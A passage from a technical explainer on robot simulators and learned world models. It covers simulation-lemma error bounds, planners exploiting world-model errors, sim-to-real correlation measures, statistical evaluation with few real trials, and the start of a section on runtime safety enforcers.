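Here $m$ is the average true value of such plans, $\tau$ is the spread of their true values, and $\sigma_i$ is the error for plan $i$. In the example, $m$ is 0.725 and $\tau$ is 0.075. The correction lowers a careful plan's estimate from 0.85 to 0.84 and a fast plan's from 0.90 to 0.79, so the careful plan wins. The correction works only if someone knows how large the error is for each plan, and nobody can know that for a constraint the simulator leaves out.

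### How wrong can a score be?

The example assumed the size of the error. A result known as the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, derives a limit on it from the simulator's accuracy at a single step. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator gets the rewards right. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to the same event.) Then for every policy

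$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, appears twice. It appears once because an error can occur at any of the roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that count, and again because each error can remove the reward from all the steps that follow, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

If $e=0.01$, the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible return is 10 and the bound is 0.9. With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100 and the bound is 99. The simulator's score is therefore useful over about ten steps but has almost no guarantee of accuracy over a hundred.

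Part of that collapse comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument charges a new error of $e$ at every step for ever, and soon counts more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They track the overlap between the simulated and real distributions instead. At least a share $1-e$ of it survives each step, so at least $(1-e)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. This gives

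$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

For $e=0.01$, the new bound is 0.83 out of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, close to the old bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is 49.7 out of 100, about half the old bound.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no proof can lower it further. Suppose the arm earns one point for each step it holds a part. It never drops the part in the simulator, but the real arm has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step and can't pick it up again. At $\gamma=0.99$, the simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50.3. A 1% error per step is hard to notice in recordings of single steps.

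The bound applies to one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr also show that the real return of the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best achievable return by at most twice the bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, twice the bound is 99.5 points out of 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the policy that a search selects.

### When the simulator puts the wrong plan first

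Errors in a simulator's scores affect which plan is chosen only if they change how the plans rank. If the simulator overrates every plan by 20 points, the best plan still comes first, but a one-point error on a single plan can reverse its order with another whose true score is less than a point away.

For this reason *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by order. A simulator is exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

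$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)>J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi')>J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The paper's main theorem covers large policy sets, meaning sets that contain some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. The theorem excludes trivial environments, where all policies earn the same. On a large set, a simulator either ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or is exploitable. A simulator that scores some unequal policies in the set as equal must therefore reverse the order of another pair.

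Suppose a search can adjust $p$, the chance that the arm grips firmly, and $q$, the chance that it takes the left-hand route. In the simulator, the return rises by 2 for each unit of $p$ and by 1 for each unit of $q$, while in reality it rises by 1 for $p$ and by 2 for $q$. Raising either probability helps in both environments. But if the search raises $p$ by 0.01 and lowers $q$ by 0.01, the simulated return goes up by 0.01 and the real return goes down by 0.01. Such a harmful trade is impossible only where the slopes in the two environments are in exactly the same proportion. The paper proves that if this holds throughout a large set of policies, the two environments must rank every policy in the set the same way.

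The theorem still holds when the set is narrowed to policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same state. A simulator may well rank three particular plans correctly, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this for a finite set. Exploitation differs here from reward hacking, in which the simulator's physics is right and its reward function is wrong. Under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has an imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies. The paper gives a counterexample to the same claim about transition models.

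A reversed pair may exist without doing any harm. The two policies may differ by a thousandth of a point, or a search may never compare them. The paper therefore also defines a graded version. A simulator is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if it ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ while reality ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For that to happen, the simulator must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least one of the two. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits such errors, and setting that limit equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a safe horizon:

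$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the one-step error, written $e$ in the lemma. As long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no larger than $H$, no pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both environments. Suppose a designer can accept reversals of up to one point, the most that a single step can earn. With a one-step error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, the error must fall to 0.01%, so planning about ten times further requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate.

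On a real bench, the weak point of this guarantee is $\delta$, which measures the error in the worst state and action, not the average error. If the simulator lacks the motor's current cap, it may predict the outcome of a fast enough lift with certainty and be wrong. $\delta$ is then 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, barely more than one step, however accurate the simulator is elsewhere. The proofs also cover only finite numbers of states and actions.

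### Searching longer for a worse plan

In November 2026, Tian, Wen and Li tested whether ordinary planners run into these reversals when they use latent world models (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*). Such a model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how actions will change those numbers. The planner receives an image of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal image's latent state. The distance between the two states is the predicted cost.

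Tian and colleagues compare this search to making adversarial examples, inputs optimised until a classifier mislabels them. They adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave a 99% probability that it was a tabby cat. By analogy, a plan is adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. The plans were executed in the benchmark's own simulator, not on a physical robot, so the experiment compares a learned model with a simulated world.

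Most of the tests used the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It samples 300 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 iterations. The plan is the average of the final distribution. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, each time from the same starting state.

On the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Plans made with the released DINO-WM model solved a peak of 56% of the 148 problems after 11 search iterations. That share fell to 39% by iteration 30 and, in a longer search, to 28% by iteration 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. With another model, LeWM, the declines were smaller, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

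These averages hide some of the losses, because a longer search also solves new problems. Tian and colleagues therefore counted the problems that the plan solved after some iteration, and how many of those the final plan failed, for thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. Some combinations used MPPI, which averages all the sampled plans and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

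| Task | World model | Search method | Share lost | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
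| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the thirteen lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost 8% or less, so a long search doesn't always lead to a large loss, and the size of the loss depends on the model and task as well as the search method.

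Tian and colleagues also tracked how selection changes during a search on Wall by executing 50 candidates from an iteration and comparing their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

The failures on Wall came from an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units in the images for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. Because the model predicted only half the true change in position, the search found oversized actions that looked right under that mistake. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's final success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of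 lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning with the original positions reached only 0.42.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The predicted cost is a poor way to detect an adversarial plan, because the search has already lowered it. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for telling failed plans from successful ones. For each, they measured the probability that a random failed plan scores as more suspicious than a random successful one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The predicted cost gave 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Measures of how unusual the predicted future looked and of how extreme the actions were reached at most 0.63. Restricting every action to the range in the training data raised the success rate on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, most adversarial plans combine ordinary actions into sequences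 whose outcomes the model mispredicts.

Their remedy is the round-trip check. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what actions would lead from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the plan doesn't fit its own predicted future. These models predict one state for every five actions, and many groups of five lead to the same place. Five moves of one unit to the right and a single move of five units end in the same spot. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five. The average squared mismatch $r(a)$ adds to the predicted cost $\hat{c}(a)$ of a plan $a$:

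$$\text{total cost}(a)=\hat{c}(a)+\beta\,\sigma_c\,\frac{r(a)}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch over the current candidates, which put the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The check only has to penalise adversarial plans enough to cancel the advantage they gain from the model's errors, so it doesn't have to identify them with certainty.

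With the check, CEM's final success rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, success rose from 0.56 to 0.94. On Reacher, a task of moving a two-jointed arm, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. Tian and colleagues suggest that the check suits tasks in which the effects of actions add up, and torques on a jointed arm don't add up so simply. The check brought no significant gain to the six combinations that had lost few problems, and with JEPA-WM on PushT success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. They recommend not adding the check to such planners.

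None of the simpler remedies did as well on Wall. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave 0.56, and tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45. Penalising disagreement among five versions of the model gave 0.61. This last method resembles SPiDR's penalty on disagreement among simulators, and it probably also misses errors that the models share, since models trained on the same faulty labels can make the same mistake.

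*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) applies a related penalty to a different quantity, the estimated return beyond the end of the plan. Several networks estimate this return, and earlier work had found that such estimates run too high during planning. For each step of a plan, the planner multiplies the networks' average estimate by the spread of their estimates and subtracts one hundredth of the product, so the penalty is largest for plans whose estimates are high but vary widely.

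### Looking again, and looking further ahead

All these success rates come from executing a whole plan without observing the result along the way. Many robots execute only the start of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which engineers call model predictive control. Each observation replaces a predicted state, so prediction errors have less time to build up. If the arm drifts another 2 millimetres from its prediction at every step, it is 50 millimetres off after 25 steps, but at most 10 millimetres off if the robot observes its position every five steps.

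Replanning removed most of the damage on Wall. Under the benchmark's own procedure, CEM reached 0.88 with its second plan, compared with 0.89 with the round-trip check. That procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. On Cube, replanning alone gave 0.70, and adding the check raised this to 0.81.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that replanning after every step helped much less when the planner looked only a short way ahead. They tested a learned model on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, with twenty episodes each. The planner predicted either five or thirty steps ahead, while an expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. Without any new observations, five-step planning succeeded in 23% of episodes and thirty-step planning in 36%. Replanning after every step raised these rates to 30% and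 52%, respectively.

Thirty-step planning takes six times as much computation as five-step planning, but when Alrasheed and colleagues limited it to the same computation, it still succeeded in 47% of episodes. Giving the five-step planner a series of nearby targets produced the largest gain, raising success from 30% to 76%. But those targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot facing a new task wouldn't have.

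Planning only a few steps ahead often fails on distant targets, even when the predictions are perfect. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts this world perfectly, success with a five-step lookahead still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model scored 40% at twenty steps. The planner scores a plan by how close it gets to the target within five steps, but a good plan may first have to move away, for instance to bring the gripper round behind an object.

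This complicates the advice to keep the planning horizon short when a simulator is inaccurate. A shorter horizon gives the search fewer chances to exploit the simulator's errors, but it can also be too short to show why a detour is necessary. In these experiments the second effect was larger. The first could be larger with a less accurate model or a search that exploits errors more aggressively.

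Replanning also does little to correct an error that the model makes every time. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to improve plans by practising inside a fixed world model. When they examined its failures on the Cube task, they found that the world model, LeWM, had predicted successful grasps, with the cube attached to the arm, when the gripper had missed. After such a miss, a new observation shows the cube still on the table, but the model may again predict that the same grasp will work.

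Sommer and Schilling repaired the world model rather than the search. They ran the trained planner, retrained the world model on the resulting runs, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model, LeWM, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another, PLDM. These figures understate the improvement because a robot that does nothing already scores 56% on this version of the task. As a share of the 44 points between that score and 100%, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM.

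Retraining on failed runs works because the planner's failures are concentrated where the model is wrong about plans the planner tends to choose, and ordinary training data may contain few such cases. However, the failed runs took place in a simulator, where a missed grasp does no damage. Sommer and Schilling also report that retraining reduced exploitation of the model's errors without eliminating it. The new planner searches the retrained model and can find errors that the old planner never reached.

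### Search error and model error

When a plan fails, developers need to know whether to improve the world model or the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve using only the world model, its cost function and a fixed computing budget. Search error is whatever the actual planner adds to that. No one can test every possible planner, but finding one that fails less often puts bounds on both errors. If the original planner fails in 10% of episodes and another fails in 4% with the same model, search error accounts for at least 6 percentage points and model error for at most 4.

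To find a better planner, Yin and colleagues looked at the actions the models were trained on. These change little within each group of five that the model reads at once, whereas CEM samples all five independently. Its random changes within a group largely cancel out, so it rarely tries a large movement in one direction. Their version chooses one action per group and holds it for all five steps. Over 1,188 simulated episodes with three world models, failures fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore due to search error, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. The share was 74% on the two navigation tasks and 34% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

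Yin and colleagues got better plans by changing which plans the search considers. They kept the number of simulated plans the same, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that more search makes plans worse. Holding an action for five steps keeps the candidates close to the movements in the training data, where the model is more reliable.

Under their definitions, a failure counts as search error if another planner would have avoided the bad plan, even when the model overrated it. Many of Tian and colleagues' adversarial plans would count as search error because an earlier iteration of the same search had solved the problem. Search error can therefore account for a large share of failures even when the model predicts poorly.

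One of Yin and colleagues' tests shows how closely the two are linked. They gave the same held actions to a different planner, which executes a single sampled plan instead of an average. It did better than CEM on the navigation tasks but worse on Push-T, where 35.4% of its five-step movements went beyond the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM.

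## How well does simulated success predict real success?

The planners in the previous section searched through thousands of plans inside one model. Engineers often use a simulator for an easier task. They want to know which of a handful of finished policies to put on the robot, and how often it will succeed there. A simulator can reliably pick the best policy but still predict its success rate poorly, and the usual measures mostly test how well it chooses.

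### Two measures, worked by hand

The more common measure is the Pearson correlation. Researchers run the same $N$ policies in the simulator and on the real robot, then calculate how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

$S_i$ is the simulated success rate of policy $i$, $R_i$ is its real success rate, and the bars mark averages over the policies. An $r$ of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an $r$ of 0 means they have no linear relation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit Kadian and colleagues with introducing this use of $r$, under the name "sim-to-real correlation coefficient".

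The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. It comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It counts only pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, and weights each mistake by how much the two policies really differ:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

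The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulated and real orders disagree and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages these over all policies, so lower is better.

Suppose three policies for the robot arm have real success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and engineers test them in two simulators:

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
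| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Policy C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with reality | | 1 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 |
| Average gap | | 0.4 | 0.067 |

In simulator 1, the policies' success rates differ from their average by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, as they do in reality, so $r=0.02/0.02=1$. In simulator 2, the differences are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so $r=0.01/0.02=0.5$. Simulator 2 ranks C above B, the reverse of their real order, and their real rates differ by 0.1, so its MMRV is $(0+0.1+0.1)/3$.

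Simulator 1 is better for choosing a policy. But an engineer who treats its score of 0.9 as a predicted success rate will expect policy A to fail about once in ten runs, when it will actually fail about five times. Subtracting 0.4 from every score would correct the predictions, but only real trials can show that 0.4 is the right number. A simulator can therefore rank policies perfectly and still predict poorly whether a given plan will work.

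### Similar correlations, very different gaps

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, reported a mean correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success, and a mean MMRV of 0.018, over seven manipulation tasks. Their system turns a video of a real scene into a simulated copy with objects that a simulated arm can grasp. They tested three to five policies on each task, with 25 runs per policy. They used the policies as released on the four easier tasks, but for the three harder ones they first fine-tuned each policy on 50 real demonstrations. The success rates below are averages over the policies, and the last three rows are the harder tasks.

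| Task | Policies | Real success | Simulated success | Correlation | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Serve fruit | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 | 0.016 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 | 0.016 |
| Clear a table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 | 0.016 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 | 0.067 |
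| Stack dishes | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 | 0 |

Simulated and real success rates correlate about equally well on the easier tasks (0.92 on average) and the harder ones (0.90), but a policy's two rates differ by an average of 9 percentage points on the easier tasks and 36 on the harder ones. On the drawer task, the policy π0 succeeded in 48% of real runs and 4% of simulated ones. A minimum score of 30% in simulation would have ruled out all three drawer policies, though they succeeded in 32% to 60% of real runs.

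Three policies are also very few. Random guessing would put them in the right order one time in six.

Much of the error on the drawer task seems to come from opening the drawer. When the simulated runs began with the drawer already open, the three policies' success rates rose from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%. Giving the simulated runs this kind of head start on all three harder tasks raised the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. But this compares part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality, so it helps to rank policies without making the simulator more accurate about the drawer.

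None of these policies had trained in the simulated copies. Ranawaka and colleagues also report results for policies that had, and these are much less encouraging for choosing a policy by its simulated score. On the drawer task, a version of the policy π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 20% of real ones. A version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones. A third version, trained on both kinds, also scored 60% in simulation but reached 92% on the real robot. The simulated scores therefore ranked the version that did worst on the real robot above the middle one and level with the best.

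The study's two models and three tasks give six comparisons between training on simulated data and training on real data. In five, the version trained on simulated data scores higher in simulation but the version trained on real data does better on the real robot, although two of the real-robot differences are only 4 points. In the sixth, both versions score zero in simulation. A policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's errors, much as a search can, and a correlation measured on policies trained outside the simulator doesn't measure this dependence.

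### When the test conditions change

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks with one type of real robot arm. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, the type of model that Jin and colleagues trained.) The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, changing the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled. Each policy had 20 simulated runs and 5 real ones for each task and kind of change, for a total of 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

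| Benchmark | Mean correlation | Range across kinds of change | Mean MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.672 to 0.882 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.241 to 0.987 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.086 to 0.701 | 0.128 |

The ranges matter more than the means because the results varied widely between conditions. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the scene looked different. The SIMPLER figures cover fewer tasks and no unfamiliar objects, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

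A simulator can also give misleading results about which changes reduce performance most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced the policies' performance most, followed by new positions, new wording and a new appearance. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new positions reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did, so engineers relying on it might work on the wrong weakness.

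Briefly training the policies in REALM before testing them there raised the mean correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved the MMRV. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt performance than it was with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The training is meant to make simulated scores more informative, and even the helpful amount lowered some policies' success on tasks such as stacking cubes.

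A policy's simulated score also depends on test settings that people rarely report with it. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* with LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. Two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, each succeeded from about 98% of the standard starting positions on a set of ten tasks. In six of those tasks, the object to be picked up starts in the same place every time. When Ide and colleagues moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only the placements where a different policy usually succeeded, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

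They also give a small mathematical example of how this can happen. The state is a number $x$ that follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+a_t$, and a run fails if $x$ reaches 1 or −1. One policy always chooses $a=-0.6x$, which halves $x$ at every step. Another does the same while $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, but does nothing outside that range, so $x$ grows until the run fails. In tests that start between −0.5 and 0.5, the two policies behave identically and never fail, so running more of these tests would never reveal the difference. If the starts are spread evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the second policy survives only about 53% of the time.

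Success also depended on the wording of the instruction and how often the policy made observations. Adding two irrelevant words to the instructions lowered one policy's success rate by 76 percentage points. In another simulator, X-VLA never succeeded when it executed 5 actions between observations, but succeeded in 94% of runs when it executed 30. If the real robot runs with different settings from the simulated one, the two success rates are measurements of different systems.

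Ide and colleagues tested whether their more varied starting positions would predict real results better. They ran five policies through 3,876 simulated episodes and compared the rankings with published success rates from real robots. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.60 for both the standard and the varied starts. Five policies form ten pairs, so if there were no ties, eight pairs were in the right order and two were reversed. A random ranking would do at least as well about 12% of the time. The MMRV was 0.064 for the standard starts and 0.056 for the varied ones, too small a difference to show an improvement. The varied starts did expose weaknesses that the standard ones missed, but with only five policies, the test had little chance of showing that they also predict real rankings better.

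### Testing a robot inside a generated video

Physics simulators need a model of every object, and they handle soft materials and people badly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics engine with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator. The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras would show next, given their current images and a series of planned arm poses. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot completed the task.

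The study compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy for a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including later tests, it involved more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to add new backgrounds, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the starting images, then built the same scenes on real tables. For their best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. Predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation covers only a few kinds of change for one policy, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranks policies. When the task involved an unfamiliar object, every policy did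 badly and the model's predictions didn't reliably distinguish between them.

Generated video is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous to stage. When the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors inside. Choromanski and colleagues recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They show selected examples and don't report what share of the predicted dangers turned out to be real, or how many real dangers the model missed. The generator also makes errors that no physics engine would. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

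### What thirty real trials can establish

All these comparisons treat the real success rates as the truth, although they are estimates too. Suppose the arm delivers its part in 24 of 30 real runs. The observed rate is 0.8, but the true rate $p$ could be higher or lower. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, includes every $p$ that satisfies

$$|0.8-p|\;\le\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

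The square root is the typical size of chance variation in 30 runs, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 of these units of its center. The condition holds for success rates from about 0.63 to 0.90, so a simulator that predicted 65% and one that predicted 90% would both be consistent with this result.

| Real successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
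| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Comparing two policies is even harder. If one succeeds in 24 of 30 runs and the other in 18 of 30, the observed difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −3 to 43. Even SPiDR's ten faultless trials on the Go1 robot, described earlier, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

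Most robotics studies use 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, adds simulated trials to the real ones without assuming that the simulator is right. It runs $n$ real trials, simulates the same $n$ situations, and then simulates $N$ more. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ a simulated one, the estimate of the policy's real average is

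$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The left-hand sum is the average simulated score, and the right-hand sum corrects it by the average error in the matched pairs. In one experiment, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to pick up many other objects, with partial credit for a grasp. The simulated average over all objects was 0.175. In the 60 matched pairs, the real average was 0.246 and the simulated average was 0.188. Adding the difference of 0.058 to 0.175 gives an estimate of 0.233.

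The 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval for the policy's real average from a width of 0.187 to 0.160. Badithela and colleagues would have needed about a third more real trials to get an equally narrow interval without the simulations. Each of the 60 real scores was an average over five starting positions, so the experiment still took 300 robot runs.

Whether the simulations help depends on how much the errors $Y_i-f_i$ vary. If the simulator is always too low by the same amount, a few pairs are enough to find the correction. If its errors vary more than the real scores do, adding simulated trials only adds noise. Badithela and colleagues tested π0 in two further experiments, which differed only in the starting positions:

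| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of errors | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, the average score was 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation, a gap of only 5 points. The correlation was still about zero because nearly every run succeeded, leaving little variation to predict. Simulator 1 in the worked example showed the opposite pattern, with a perfect correlation and a gap of 40 points.

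More simulation can't fully replace real trials. With 60 pairs, Badithela and colleagues ran as many as 50,000 extra simulations, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects are statistically similar to the real ones. In these experiments, the extra objects came from a different collection, and the researchers removed the kinds of object that had no real counterpart.

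### Was a safety filter running?

None of the five studies mentions a runtime safety filter, in simulation or on a real robot, though some describe their set-ups in detail. Ranawaka and colleagues specify the arm's controller and note that it corrects errors more strongly in simulation. Badithela and colleagues match the camera positions, control rate and table texture between simulation and the real set-up. Ide and colleagues ran only simulations and took their real success rates from earlier publications, without saying whether those robots had filters. The real arms probably had at least the motor protection described earlier, which simulators usually omit.

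Choromanski and colleagues discuss a safety layer, but only one that could reject an instruction, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, before the robot moves. They left such instructions out because the danger is clear without simulating the movement. If a safety layer was running when the real robot reached for the block or closed the laptop, it didn't prevent the unsafe movement. A test that checks only whether the robot followed the instruction would count closing the laptop on the scissors as a success.

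A filter that exists only on the real robot can change these measures even if the simulated physics has no errors. With simulator 1, suppose policy A moves so fast that the filter stops three-fifths of its successful runs. A's real success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while B and C stay at 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.5, and the MMRV rises from 0 to 0.167. If the filter instead stops a fifth of every policy's successful runs, the rates become 0.4, 0.32 and 0.24, and the correlation is still 1.

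SureSim would handle either case better, because its correction accounts for anything that makes real scores differ from simulated ones. If the filter is on during the paired trials and stays the same afterwards, the estimate will be right on average. But it won't separate runs the filter stopped from runs in which the arm dropped the part.

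## How does a runtime enforcer decide what may be executed?

An enforcer needs an input, a test and a response. For the robot arm's speed rule, the input is the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person, the test compares the speed with 25 centimetres per second, and the response lowers the commanded speed. Other rules depend on what a program has already done, or on what a machine could still do if something went wrong. Computer security researchers developed much of the theory for rules about past actions, and control engineers developed most of the methods for rules about possible future actions.

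### Halting a program before it breaks a rule

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed enforcers that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. The enforcer examines the sequence of steps so far and the step the program is about to take. It tests them with a security automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them.

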